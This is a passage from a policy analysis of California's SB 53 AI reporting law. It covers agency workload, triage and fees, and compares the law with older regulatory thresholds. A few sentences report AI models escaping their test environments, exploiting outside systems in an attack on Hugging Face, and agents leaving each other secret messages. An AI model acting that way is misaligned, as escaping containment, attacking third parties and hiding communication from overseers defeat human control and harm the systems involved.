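The number of summaries doesn't depend on the number of models. Six large companies that each release five covered models in a year post 30 transparency reports and file 24 summaries. If each released ten models, they would post 60 reports and still file 24 summaries, although each summary might be longer. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the number of models above 10^26 grows almost twelvefold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028, but OES could receive the same number of summaries each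 year.

Start-ups don't add to the total either, because a developer below the $500 million revenue screen files no summaries. The number of filers is more likely to grow through large companies outside the AI industry, because the screen counts revenue from any line of business. A bank or carmaker that trained its own general-purpose model above 10^26 operations would owe the same summaries as OpenAI. Few would train one at the $70 million such a run cost in mid-2024, but at $10 million it would be an ordinary project for a company that size. This is the most plausible way for California to get from ten large developers to 40, and most of the newcomers would probably be well behind the frontier.

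The number of incident reports depends on what models do and on how the law defines an incident. The present definition is so narrow that it did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. The Governor of California announced the state's proposals for wider reporting after what the announcement called dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. If a new definition made 36 such incidents reportable in a year, and each took 40 hours to review, the reviews would take 1,440 hours, as much as reviewing the summaries from 36 more large developers.

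The table combines the two kinds of filing. It assumes that OES's two people spend half their time, a combined 1,800 hours a year, on review and the rest on running the portal, protecting the files and writing the annual report.

| Large developers | Incidents a year | Hours on summaries | Hours on incidents | Share of available time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 400 | 200 | 33% |
| 40 | 5 | 1,600 | 200 | 100% |
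| 10 | 36 | 400 | 1,440 | 102% |
| 40 | 36 | 1,600 | 1,440 | 169% |

The hours per filing are guesses, and a serious incident could take far more than 40. If the guesses are right, two people can handle either four times as many firms or about seven times as many incidents, but not both. A legislature that widens the definition of an incident would use up the spare time that lets the agency handle filings from firms the threshold covers unnecessarily.

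Some reports don't depend on the compute threshold. The Act encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold, and members of the public can report any incident they believe qualifies. OES may ignore the public's reports, but someone has to look at them first.

### What OES has received so far

Companies and the public use the same secure portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page places under the agency's cybersecurity centre. OES doesn't appear to have published how many submissions it has received. Its first annual report to the legislature and the governor is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will contain anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents OES has reviewed. The Act doesn't require the report to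 include the number of companies that filed summaries, so it may not show whether the quarterly filings are coming in at all.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, Mission Local reports. Her committee's *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025* (2026) was set for 27 October.

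A low count in January would be hard to interpret, because serious incidents might be rare, the definition might exclude most of them, or companies might not be reporting. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed models escaping containment, and that other developers might have had such incidents without disclosing them. Meta has since disclosed incidents of its own.

The state's most demanding work came from outside the portal. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face attack and then subpoenaed the company, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, an October 2026 article for a privacy professionals' association. The investigation followed disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face.

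The governor's budget gives some idea of how much staff time such cases take. Justice asked for two deputy attorneys general and a legal secretary to pursue illegal online gambling, and expected them to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At that rate, the eight positions for SB 53 could handle roughly three to five cases at once, and the OpenAI investigation might be one of them for years. But Justice would need that staff time to enforce the law against companies at the frontier even if the threshold covered nobody else.

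### Other agencies, and what a headcount leaves out

New York's new office, in the state's Department of Financial Services, will have more to process per company than OES does, because it will receive a disclosure statement from each large developer as well as incident reports and risk summaries. If the summaries arrive quarterly, ten large developers would send it 40 summaries a year and at least ten statements. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the office has no caseload yet to compare with California's.

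Comparing OES's staff numbers with those of the EU's AI Office or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be misleading. The AI Office also oversees duties to evaluate models, reduce their risks and keep them secure, so reading reports is only part of its staff's work. The US center mainly tests models and develops standards, and federal policy on AI safety has been mostly voluntary. Either body could have many more people than OES has working on SB 53 and still be no better at reviewing quarterly summaries.

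Staffing and budget figures also don't measure how well an agency can evaluate the reports. To judge whether a company has understated the risk from an unreleased model, a reviewer needs to know how developers test models and how to recognize a weak test. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note in their guide to implementing the law that the companies hold much of this expertise. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the guide, has since moved to OES, and one such hire may improve the reviews more than several generalists would.

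Better evidence of quality would be how long a filing waits before someone reads it, how often OES asks a company a follow-up question, and how often a filing leads another agency to act. The annual report need not include any of this. Even an expert reviewer can have only a thin summary to work from, because the Act gives OES no express power to demand the assessment behind it. The Attorney General can issue a subpoena, but only after someone is suspicious.

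### Whether routine filings hide the important one

For agencies, the most important objection to low-burden reporting is that unimportant reports can bury the important ones. Critics say this has already happened with the reports American banks file on their customers' transactions.

Suppose all 40 large developers send their summaries at the end of each quarter, and each summary takes ten hours to review. Two people who spend half their time on review have about 36 hours a week between them, so they would need 11 weeks to finish the 400 hours of work, nearly the whole quarter. If one summary contained a warning and they read the summaries in random order, they would reach it after five or six weeks on average. With ten developers, they would finish the whole batch in under three weeks.

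The delay comes mostly from developers filing at once. If the same 160 summaries were spread evenly over the year, about three would arrive each week and take 31 hours, so the staff could barely keep up. OES could get most of that benefit by asking developers to file in different weeks, but it could not require this because the Act lets each developer set its own schedule.

Spreading out the filings wouldn't prevent fatigue, because a reviewer who has read 150 reassuring summaries will probably read the next one less carefully. The problem is worst when most filings come from companies that didn't need covering. If 30 of the 40 large developers have only outdated models, then 120 of the 160 summaries are probably routine, and reading them takes 1,200 of the 1,800 available hours. That would leave 600 hours for the ten frontier developers and every incident.

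Dilution at this scale is still a much smaller problem than it would be for an agency receiving thousands of filings. OES could hire a third person for roughly $309,000 a year and clear the backlog in most of these scenarios. The stronger objection is that legislatures often don't fund such a position, particularly when the law's supporters have told them that reporting is cheap.

### Triage, shorter forms, fees and outside readers

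An agency can decide what to read first without changing who has to file. Suppose a reviewer spends one hour on each of the 160 summaries, then gives a full ten-hour review only to the one in five that look most important. The first pass takes 160 hours and the full reviews take 320, for a total of 480 hours instead of 1,600.

Triage of this kind could correct much of the threshold's over-inclusion. The law covers models based on a count of operations, but a reviewer can put a company's newest and most capable model first and a two-year-old model last. The published transparency reports help because they give each model's release date and, for large developers, the results of risk assessments. Someone concerned with absolute danger would want a different order.

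Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models improve, so a triage method that works for five reports a year may not work for 50.

The current incident form has only four short items, which give reviewers little basis for sorting reports. The company's stated reason for reporting would let them distinguish a death from a case of deception, but the form has no question about how capable the model was or whether the problem was continuing. Adding a question on each would save reviewers time and take companies a few minutes. A deadline shorter than 15 days, such as the 48 hours some have proposed, would produce earlier but less complete reports, and companies would amend more of them later.

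Triage works badly when a company plays down a risk, because the reviewer sorts by the company's own description. Reading a random sample of the low-priority summaries in full would help. If OES read one in ten of the 128 it had set aside, it would spend about 130 more hours and might discover that its sorting was missing risks.

Varying the filing requirements by company would reduce the agency's workload. The Act's flexible schedule already allows something like this. If the 30 developers with only outdated models filed once a year and the ten at the frontier filed quarterly, OES would receive 70 summaries instead of 160. A company could also confirm in one line that nothing had changed, as CCIA wanted for the federal rule. But a company that has stopped testing an old model may sincerely believe that nothing has changed, and the Act's ban on false statements excuses statements made reasonably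 and in good faith.

The Act also lets OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. The federal rule need not require reports to be sent to California, so the state's caseload would fall partly because the state would receive less information.

Fees could make an agency's budget grow with its caseload. Under the governor's budget, California would pay for SB 53 from its general fund. But the state usually sets fees to cover the full cost of regulating an industry, according to its Legislative Analyst's Office, as reported in the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's agenda. New York will charge large developers a share of its office's costs.

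If California charged each large developer $61,800 a year, ten developers would cover OES's $618,000, and 40 would bring in nearly $2.5 million, enough to fund eight positions. But a fee moves the cost from the state to the companies, including companies the law didn't need to cover. A firm with one dated model might spend more on the fee than on writing its report. If the fee also covered Justice's positions, ten developers would pay about $272,000 each, and the law would be hard to call cheap for them.

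Fee income can also fall while the work grows. California's main firearms fund collected just over $43 million in 2020–21, when gun sales were high, and is now expected to collect around $32 million a year. Its spending has risen, and the governor proposed moving $8 million of its costs to the general fund for three years to keep it solvent. A fee paid by a handful of AI companies could be even less steady, since a single merger would reduce the number of payers.

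Researchers, journalists and rival companies can read the published reports at no cost to the state, and may read them more expertly than officials. But they can't help with the confidential filings, which create most of the state's burden. CalMatters (2025) reports that nobody can obtain the incident reports through a public-records request. The legislature and the governor can receive them, possibly with trade secrets removed. The Act also exempts the summaries of internal risk from public-records requests. The legislature said that releasing such information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

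Outside researchers sometimes learn more when a company gives them access. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research access to its records, and their report described agents leaving each other secret messages. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregularities in May. It also reports that the researchers agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards.

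OES could still make outside scrutiny more useful, without releasing any filings, by publishing the number of companies that sent summaries each quarter. Outsiders could compare that number with the number of companies known to have large models and large revenues. If researchers expected 12 filers and OES counted only eight, the Attorney General would have a reason to ask questions. The count would take OES very little time.

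## What happened to fixed thresholds in older laws

American law has many older fixed thresholds, some of which have had fifty years to become outdated. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and investment managers must disclose their shareholdings once those holdings reach $100 million. Other thresholds have determined which factories need a permit and which banks face stricter supervision. If an over-inclusive threshold does little harm when it triggers only reporting and a lot when it triggers heavier duties, we would expect lawmakers to have felt little need to update the first two thresholds and to have faced pressure to change the others.

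That is roughly what happened. But the reporting thresholds also lasted because somebody wanted the extra reports, and neglecting them had costs.

### The $10,000 cash report

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 makes financial institutions report large cash transactions, so that investigators can trace the proceeds of crime. Congress left the definition of "large" to the Treasury, which chose $10,000 in a 1972 regulation. A bank, casino or money transmitter that handles more than that in cash for one person in one day must send a currency transaction report (CTR) to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. The report includes the person's name, address and taxpayer number, and doesn't imply any suspicion. A bank that suspects something has to file a separate suspicious activity report (SAR).

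The Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 threshold for inflation. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), $10,000 in 1972 was equivalent to $72,880 in 2023. Yearly filings rose from 12.9 million in fiscal 2002 to 20.9 million in fiscal 2023, and adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut filings by at least 90% in every year since 2014. The American Bankers Association (2024), which lobbies for banks, dates the threshold to 80 years ago rather than 1972 and estimates its present equivalent at nearly $170,000.

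Investigators never open most of these reports. Financial institutions filed about 167 million of them from fiscal 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% through FinCEN's search portal during those years. Some agencies also copy the reports into their own systems. Through the portal and these systems combined, agencies opened fewer than 3% of the ten years' reports during fiscal 2023. Both figures are rough because investigators can read some details on the search screen without opening a report or leaving a record, while downloading a batch of 5,000 counts as opening all of them.

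Each report costs little. FinCEN estimated that one takes about eight minutes, and GAO calculated the cost at about $3.40. Three of the bank and credit union representatives GAO interviewed found this reasonable, but others put the cost at $10 to $81, partly because managers and compliance staff also check the forms. For 20.9 million reports, the total is $71 million a year at $3.40 each and $1.7 billion at $81 each. If investigators open 5.4% of them, filers spend between $63 and $1,500 for each report opened. AI laws, by contrast, produce only a few dozen reports a year, but each might cost $100,000.

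The threshold also creates work for banks on transactions below it. A bank has to add up a person's cash transactions over the day, and one large bank told GAO that it collects details from people moving as little as $500, in case later transactions take the total past $10,000. AI developers that have to document their compute because they might cross 10^26 are in a similar position.

Agencies open few of the reports but want to keep receiving all of them. GAO surveyed the 327 agencies with direct access, of which 60% replied. It estimated that 96% had used CTRs in the previous three years and that 76% thought a higher threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime. Investigators mostly use the reports as an archive they can search for a suspect's name, so the millions of reports about other people don't get in the way. Such an archive can be worth keeping even if most of it is never read,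 because nobody knows in advance which names will matter.

Officials also told GAO that criminals who know about the threshold change their behaviour in ways that make them easier to catch. Many split their deposits to stay under $10,000, which is itself a crime and a reason for the bank to file a suspicious activity report. SB 53 has no comparable rule against stopping a training run just short of 10^26 operations.

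The loss to police from a higher threshold is harder to estimate. An estimated 90% of agencies could have used suspicious activity reports in place of currency transaction reports (CTRs), and 64% could have done so about as efficiently. Few agencies track what their searches of the reports lead to. IRS criminal investigators do, and from 2020 to 2022 about 35 of their cases a year began with a CTR.

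California's emergency services office would presumably read its risk summaries one at a time, but the archive would still have some use. A summary that nobody read carefully in 2027 could help investigators in 2029 if the company had an accident with the model it describes, though by then it would be too late to serve as a warning.

### A number the agency could have changed

The Treasury has always been free to raise the threshold, because Congress didn't write the number into the statute. America's Credit Unions (2024), a trade group, made this point in a letter asking FinCEN to raise the threshold to $30,000. FinCEN studied an increase with an advisory group in 2004 and asked users of the reports about it in 2019, but left the threshold unchanged both times. A law that took effect in January 2021 ordered the Treasury to review the threshold and report to Congress within about a year.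 The Treasury still hadn't reported by July 2024, and officials cited competing priorities. FinCEN agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations, including one to reduce unused reports, but GAO lists them all as open.

Pressure to raise the threshold has grown since. At a hearing in July 2026, lawmakers from both parties pushed for an increase, and FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, replied that the Treasury's leadership was discussing it (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). But FinCEN had left the change out of a related rule proposal. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was working on higher thresholds that would depend on how long a bank had known its customer (PYMNTS, 2026, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*). One bill in Congress, summarised by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), would raise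 the figure to $30,000 and make the Treasury adjust it for inflation every five years. A House committee has sent another, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, to the full House.

Meanwhile FinCEN has lowered the threshold in some places. In 2025 it ordered some money services businesses near the Mexican border, such as cheque cashers, to report cash transactions of more than $200. A later order raised the figure to $1,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware*, and Blankenship's *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (2026) reports that FinCEN has applied the $1,000 figure to certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico. Papers, Please!, a campaign group that opposes such rules, reports in *9th circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (2026) that a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against a cash reporting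 order.

This history weakens the case for replacing a fixed compute threshold with one set by an agency. The clause that California's legislature removed from SB 53 would have required the Attorney General to write at least one new definition after January 2027, but the Attorney General could then have left it unchanged for as long as the Treasury has left its own. People who distrust agency discretion can also point out that FinCEN has extended cash reporting more readily than it has narrowed it. But agencies sometimes drop plans to expand such requirements. In November 2026, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a proposal to cut the record-keeping threshold for some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250, as EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* reports.

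The Treasury did try exemptions, which reduce over-inclusion without moving the threshold. Since the late 1990s, banks have been able to stop reporting on certain customers, such as government agencies, companies listed on the major stock exchanges, and some other businesses that the banks review every year. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2008) recommended more use of these exemptions when banks and others were filing about 15 million reports a year. In 2023 they filed about 21 million.

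The exemptions did little because large banks mostly don't want them. Their representatives told GAO that exempting a customer takes more time, costs more and carries more legal risk than filing the report. Smaller banks found that few of their customers qualified. The main exchanges list about 6,000 companies, while nearly 11 million business customers appeared in the 2023 reports.

Arnold and Bernardo's suggestion that AI laws exempt models with a harmless record could fail in the same way. If a small developer can file a transparency report for $5,900, it won't pay a lawyer $20,000 to prove it doesn't have to. An exemption from a licence or a yearly audit would be worth much more, so firms would be more likely to apply for it. Exemptions therefore do the least to correct over-inclusion where the duty is cheap, though they are also least needed there.

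### When more reports carry less information

The economist Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) how a reporting system can deteriorate as reports multiply. He modelled SARs, which depend on a bank's judgement. The bank observes its customers' transactions, forms a private opinion of how suspicious each one is, and decides which to report. It may be fined if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but it faces no penalty for an unnecessary report. The government sees only which transactions the bank reported, and uses the reports to choose what to investigate.

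A simplified version of the bank's decision is to report a transaction whenever

p × F > c

where p is the chance that the transaction is laundering, F is the fine the bank expects if it stays silent and is wrong, and c is the cost of a report. If a report costs $50 and the expected fine is $500, the bank reports anything with more than a 10% chance of being laundering. If the government raises the expected fine to $50,000, the bank reports anything above 0.1%.

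Suppose that 20 of a bank's transactions exceed the 10% mark, six of which are laundering, and that 1,000 exceed the 0.1% mark, ten of which are. Investigators have time for 20 reports. Under the small fine, they check all 20 reports they receive and catch six launderers. Under the large fine, they receive 1,000 reports that look alike to them, and checking 20 at random catches 0.2 launderers on average. The larger set includes four more guilty transactions, but the government can no longer tell which transactions the bank found most suspicious, and it would get no guidance at all if the bank reported every transaction.

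Takáts concluded that fines can be too high, and proposed lowering them or charging banks a small fee for each report. His evidence was mainly American. After the Patriot Act of 2001 and a series of larger fines, banks filed many more SARs, while the number of prosecutions for money laundering fell. This fits the model but doesn't establish it, since prosecutors' priorities also changed after the September 2001 attacks, and laundering itself may have changed. Some later evidence supports the idea that fear of penalties drives filing. Large banks often report customers they could exempt, as one would expect if they can be penalized for failing to report but not for reporting too much.

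Other evidence suggests that high volumes don't make reports useless. Banks and other institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of split deposits in SARs each year from 2019 to 2023, and GAO found that agencies opened these reports through the portal more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022. Takáts assumes that the government can't rank the reports it receives, but investigators who can search by name can pick out the reports on anyone they already suspect. High volumes do more harm when investigators use the reports to find new suspects.

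The model applies only to parts of SB 53. Whether a run passed 10^26 operations is mostly a matter of arithmetic, so a larger penalty wouldn't produce more transparency reports on models the law doesn't cover. For incident reports, though, a company has to judge whether an event qualifies. If a large developer thinks it has a 20% chance of paying the maximum $1 million fine for not reporting a qualifying event, its expected fine is $200,000. If a report costs $5,000 to prepare, filing costs less on average whenever the chance that the event qualifies exceeds 2.5%.

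California shows no sign of such a flood of reports, and a legislator there has wondered whether anybody was reporting at all. A company may also expect an incident report to attract an investigation or leak to the press, a deterrent that Takáts's banks didn't face in the same way. The risk of a flood would rise if the state widened the definition of an incident and raised the fines at the same time.

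### The $100 million line for investment managers

In 1975 Congress required investment managers with at least $100 million in American shares to report their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Managers report on Form 13F, which the SEC created in 1978. The form is due every quarter and becomes public. As share prices rose and the market grew, the number of managers above the $100 million threshold reached about 5,000.

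In July 2020 the SEC proposed raising the Form 13F reporting threshold to $3.5 billion. The SEC's *Reporting Threshold for Institutional Investment Managers* describes this as the first update in 45 years, intended to reflect changes in the size and structure of the stock market. About 90% of managers would no longer have had to file, but the remaining 10% held more than 90% of the reported value, according to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Proposes to Increase Form 13F Reporting Threshold* (2020). Schulte Roth & Zabel's *SEC Proposal to Substantially Reduce Form 13F Reporting Obligations* (2020) notes that the proposal would also have had SEC staff review the threshold every five years.

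On these figures, the change would spare 4,500 firms the work of reporting and lose under a tenth of the information. But SEC commissioner Allison Herren Lee opposed it, and ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Move Could Cause 90% Drop in Investment Managers Reporting Quarterly Holdings* (2020) reports that several securities experts did too. Lee objected that the public would lose sight of managers with about $2.3 trillion in assets, an average of roughly $500 million each. She also thought the SEC had greatly overstated the savings and contradicted its own earlier analysis of them.

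Her third objection was legal. The statute sets the threshold at $100 million "or such lesser amount" as the SEC may choose, as Schulte Roth & Zabel explain, so on its face it lets the agency lower the number but not raise it. The SEC relied instead on a separate power to exempt classes of managers, a theory nobody tested in court. Listed companies, which use the filings to find out who owns their shares, also opposed the proposal, as did many individual investors. The SEC never adopted it.

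The managers bore the cost of over-inclusion, while outsiders benefited. Over half a century, investors, journalists and company executives had come to rely on the extra reports, and they defended those reports. If researchers came to rely on AI transparency reports from second-rank developers, they would probably defend them too. Such reliance could be a good reason to keep the reports, or it could merely explain why nobody manages to remove them.

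Form 13F also gave the SEC the information it needed to choose a new threshold. The agency could calculate that a $3.5 billion line would keep over 90% of the reported value only because it already had reports from managers below that line. SB 53 won't give California the same kind of information, because none of the seven items in its basic transparency report is the model's training compute. The Department of Technology couldn't learn from even a decade of these reports how many models were trained with between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, or what those models can do.

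### Permits and reports for greenhouse gases

The Clean Air Act requires a company to get a permit and install the best available pollution controls when it builds or expands a "major" source of pollution. A source is major if it could emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year, or 100 tons in listed industries such as oil refining. The Act also requires an operating permit for sources above 100 tons. These thresholds suited pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, which only large plants release in such amounts, but a hotel or a school can release 100 tons of carbon dioxide from its boiler.

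In 2007 the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then regulated emissions from cars, and concluded in 2010 that the permit rules now applied to greenhouse gases too. It also calculated what the statutory thresholds would mean. The Court repeated the EPA's figures in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014):

| | Before | With greenhouse gases at the statutory thresholds |
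|---|---|---|
| Construction permit applications a year | About 800 | Nearly 82,000 |
| Cost to agencies of construction permits, a year | $12 million | Over $1.5 billion |
| Sources needing an operating permit | Under 15,000 | About 6.1 million |
| Cost to agencies of operating permits, a year | $62 million | $21 billion |

The newly covered sources would have spent another $147 billion on permits, and builders would have waited up to ten years for approval.

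The EPA decided not to apply the statute as written. Its Tailoring Rule of June 2010 raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons a year for new sources and 75,000 for expansions. The agency argued that Congress couldn't have wanted the absurd result of applying the statutory thresholds to greenhouse gases. The Supreme Court agreed that the result was absurd but held that an agency has no power to rewrite a clear number in a statute. Because the statutory numbers made no sense for greenhouse gases, the Court concluded that greenhouse gases alone don't make a source major.

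The Court still let the EPA require greenhouse gas controls at sources that needed a construction permit anyway because of other pollutants. Those sources produced about 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, and the EPA had hoped to reach 86%. Millions of extra permits would have been a very expensive way to cover the rest. But settling the matter took a lawsuit and four years, because the EPA couldn't change a fixed 100-ton threshold that everybody agreed was wrong for the purpose. The agencies that administer the American AI laws can't change the 10^26 threshold either.

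The EPA had introduced a greenhouse gas reporting rule eight months before the Tailoring Rule. Congress had ordered it to collect the data and let it choose "appropriate thresholds". The EPA chose 25,000 metric tons a year for most facilities, which covered about 10,000 of them and about 85% of national emissions. It expected companies to spend $115 million in the first year and $72 million a year after that. Industry complained, but nothing like the permit crisis followed, and the EPA began publishing the companies' data in January 2012.

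The reporting programme was affordable mainly because the EPA set its threshold well, at a hundred times the 250-ton permit line. The agency had trouble with permits and little with reports for the same gases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the type of duty makes the difference. Reporting cost $11,500 per facility in the first year, and permits would have cost the newly covered sources about $24,000 each, so the cost per source differed by a factor of only two, while the number of sources differed by a factor of about 600. If the EPA had demanded reports from all 6.1 million sources above 100 tons, and each had spent just $1,000 a year, the total would have been $6.1 billion.

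The EPA had kept both N and f in the cost formula small. A legislature that relies on a small f and does nothing to limit N takes a risk the EPA avoided, although N will be far smaller for AI models than for boilers. Reporting-only rules aren't guaranteed to survive, either. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end reporting for most of the facilities, partly to save them money.

### The $50 billion line for banks

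After the financial crisis of 2008, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter rules on bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. They had to hold more capital and easily sold assets, be tested on how they would fare in a recession, and write plans for how they could fail in an orderly way. Congress wanted to restrain banks whose collapse could damage the whole economy, but the $50 billion threshold also covered regional banks that mostly took deposits and made loans.

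Barney Frank, who had chaired the House committee that wrote the law, agreed in 2014 that the $50 billion threshold was "arbitrary" and supported changing it, according to a report by the House Financial Services Committee. Kini (2015), a banking lawyer, testified to Congress that regulators had "exported" the threshold to an array of other contexts.

In 2018 Congress raised the threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which of the stricter rules to apply to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. Inflation explains little of this fivefold increase, since consumer prices rose by only about 15% between 2010 and 2018. Opponents had thought the threshold too low from the start, and the banks just above it faced large compliance costs and had the means to lobby.

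Supporters thought the change fitted the rules better to each bank's risk, while opponents feared it would add risk to the financial system and mainly benefit the banks concerned (Congressional Research Service, *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*, 2019). Opponents could later point to Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, above the old threshold but below the new one. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure found that the looser standards it had adopted after the 2018 law had impeded effective supervision. The review also attributed the failure to the bank's managers and to supervisors who were slow to act on problems they knew about, so the old threshold might not have saved the bank.

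Congress is now considering another increase. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Tailoring and Indexing Enhanced Regulations Act of 2025* (2025) would raise several bank thresholds to account for economic growth. A larger bill with a section of the same name would raise the $250 billion line to $370 billion (LegisLetter, *H.R. 6955*). The House passed the larger bill 270 to 155 in July 2026 (ABA Banking Journal, *House passes Main Street Capital Access Act*, 2026), and it needed 60 votes in the Senate (Williams, *Bank deregulatory bill passes House, goes to Senate*, 2026). Representative Maxine Waters had submitted an amendment to limit the whole bill to institutions with less than $100 billion (House Rules Committee, *H.R. 6955*, 2026), but the House debated the bill under a rule that allowed no amendments.

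### How far the pattern holds

| Threshold | Duty | Who can change it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 in cash (1972) | Report to FinCEN | The Treasury | Unchanged, with 20.9 million reports in fiscal 2023 |
| $100 million in shares (1975) | Public report | Congress, though the SEC may lower it | Survived a 2020 proposal to raise it to $3.5 billion |
| 25,000 tons of greenhouse gases (2009) | Public report | The EPA | Worked as planned, until the EPA proposed ending most reporting in 2025 |
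| 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant, applied to greenhouse gases in 2010 | Permit | Congress | The EPA raised it at once, and the Supreme Court narrowed its use in 2014 |
| $50 billion in bank assets (2010) | Stricter supervision | Congress | Raised to $250 billion in 2018 |

The two older reporting thresholds have not increased in half a century, while the two that trigger heavier duties caused enough trouble that their effect was changed within eight years. This supports the view that people tolerate over-inclusion much more easily when the duty is light. It is weaker evidence that the over-inclusion did no harm. By the highest estimates, cash reporting may cost filers over a billion dollars a year, mostly for records that nobody opens. Banks can afford this because each report costs so little, and for the same reason no single bank has had much to gain from a long fight over the threshold.

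Thousands of institutions bear the cost of cash reports, but the full duties of SB 53 apply only to a few AI companies with over $500 million in revenue. In that respect these companies resemble the regional banks of 2018, which were few, rich and well organised. If they found the reports a nuisance, they would be better placed than a small credit union to get the threshold raised or the law repealed. But they may not bother, since reporting costs them little compared with what a bank spends on capital rules.

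These five cases are also among the best known, and cases become well known by going wrong. An outdated threshold can last just as long when the duty is heavy. The Davis-Bacon Act requires contractors on federal building projects to pay locally prevailing wages, which can raise their costs considerably. It has applied to contracts above $2,000 since 1935, and Congress has not changed that figure because construction unions value the coverage, much as the police value cash reports. The political strength of those who gain from over-inclusion may therefore matter as much as the weight of the duty. Separating the two explanations would require more than these five cases, such as a systematic sample of federal thresholds for both light and heavy duties.

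Fixed dollar thresholds also go out of date far more slowly than compute thresholds. From 1972 to 2023 prices rose a little over sevenfold, or about 4% a year. If the compute in the largest training runs grows a little over threefold a year, as the projection in the California committee's analysis implies, it will increase by the same factor in under two years. Cash reports took 21 years to increase by 62%, partly because people were paying for more things by card, while Kumar and Manning expect the number of models above 10^26 to grow almost twelvefold in three years. If a legislature leaves a compute threshold unchanged for as long as the Treasury has left its dollar threshold, the compute threshold will be much further out of date.

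Raising the threshold once would also help less for compute than for cash reporting. Doubling the cash threshold to $20,000 would have cut the reports filed in 2023 by 65%, because so many transactions are only just above $10,000. GAO reported the same percentage for 2018. Models are spread more evenly. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, 34 models cross 10^26 in 2028, and 19 of them fall between 10^26 and roughly 10^27. If those 19 are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, doubling the threshold would remove about six of them. Removing all 19 would take a tenfold increase, and the legislature would need to make another increase of that size a few years later.

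The threshold applied to greenhouse gases didn't drift, since a ton is the same every year. The problem came from applying an old number to something its drafters hadn't had in mind, which can happen suddenly.

The most important difference between cash and compute thresholds is what they cover as they age. Inflation reduces the value of a $10,000 deposit every year, so the extra reports that an old cash threshold brings in are about smaller and smaller sums in real terms. New models trained with 10^26 operations become more capable as methods improve, so the extra reports from an old compute threshold may be about increasingly dangerous models. For someone who worries about absolute danger, the bankers' argument for raising the threshold therefore doesn't apply to AI.

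## How one compute line passes from reporting rules to heavier ones

Bank regulators copied the Dodd-Frank Act's $50 billion threshold into rules that Congress had not applied it to. Lawmakers have reused the threshold of 10^26 operations in much the same way, and faster. Between October 2023 and July 2026 they applied it to federal reports, safety mandates, export licences and compulsory audits, often copying the wording too. The burden of over-inclusion under a reporting law depends heavily on the chance that a heavier duty will later use the same threshold, and this history is the best available evidence about that chance.

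| Text | Duty above 10^26 | Wording | Other limits on coverage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | Reports to the Commerce Department | First use | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Shutdown ability, safety protocol, yearly audit, ban on unreasonably risky releases | Copies the order | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
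| AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | Licence to export model weights | Same number, own wording | Exempts models weaker than the best open one | Withdrawn May 2025 |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Reports, plus yearly audits from 2030 | Copies the order | Revenue above $100 million | Audits dropped |
| Federal AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Government testing before deployment | Copies the order | None | Not enacted |
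| California ballot proposal, January 2026 | Notice or approval before a major expansion | Same number, own wording | Several tests of company size | Proposed only |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Reports, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Follows SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | Phased in from 2027 |

### A placeholder that became a definition

President Biden's order told the Commerce Department to define which models companies should report and to keep that definition up to date. Until the department did so, the line was 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The department kept 10^26 in its 2024 proposal, and President Trump revoked the order before anyone had replaced the interim line.

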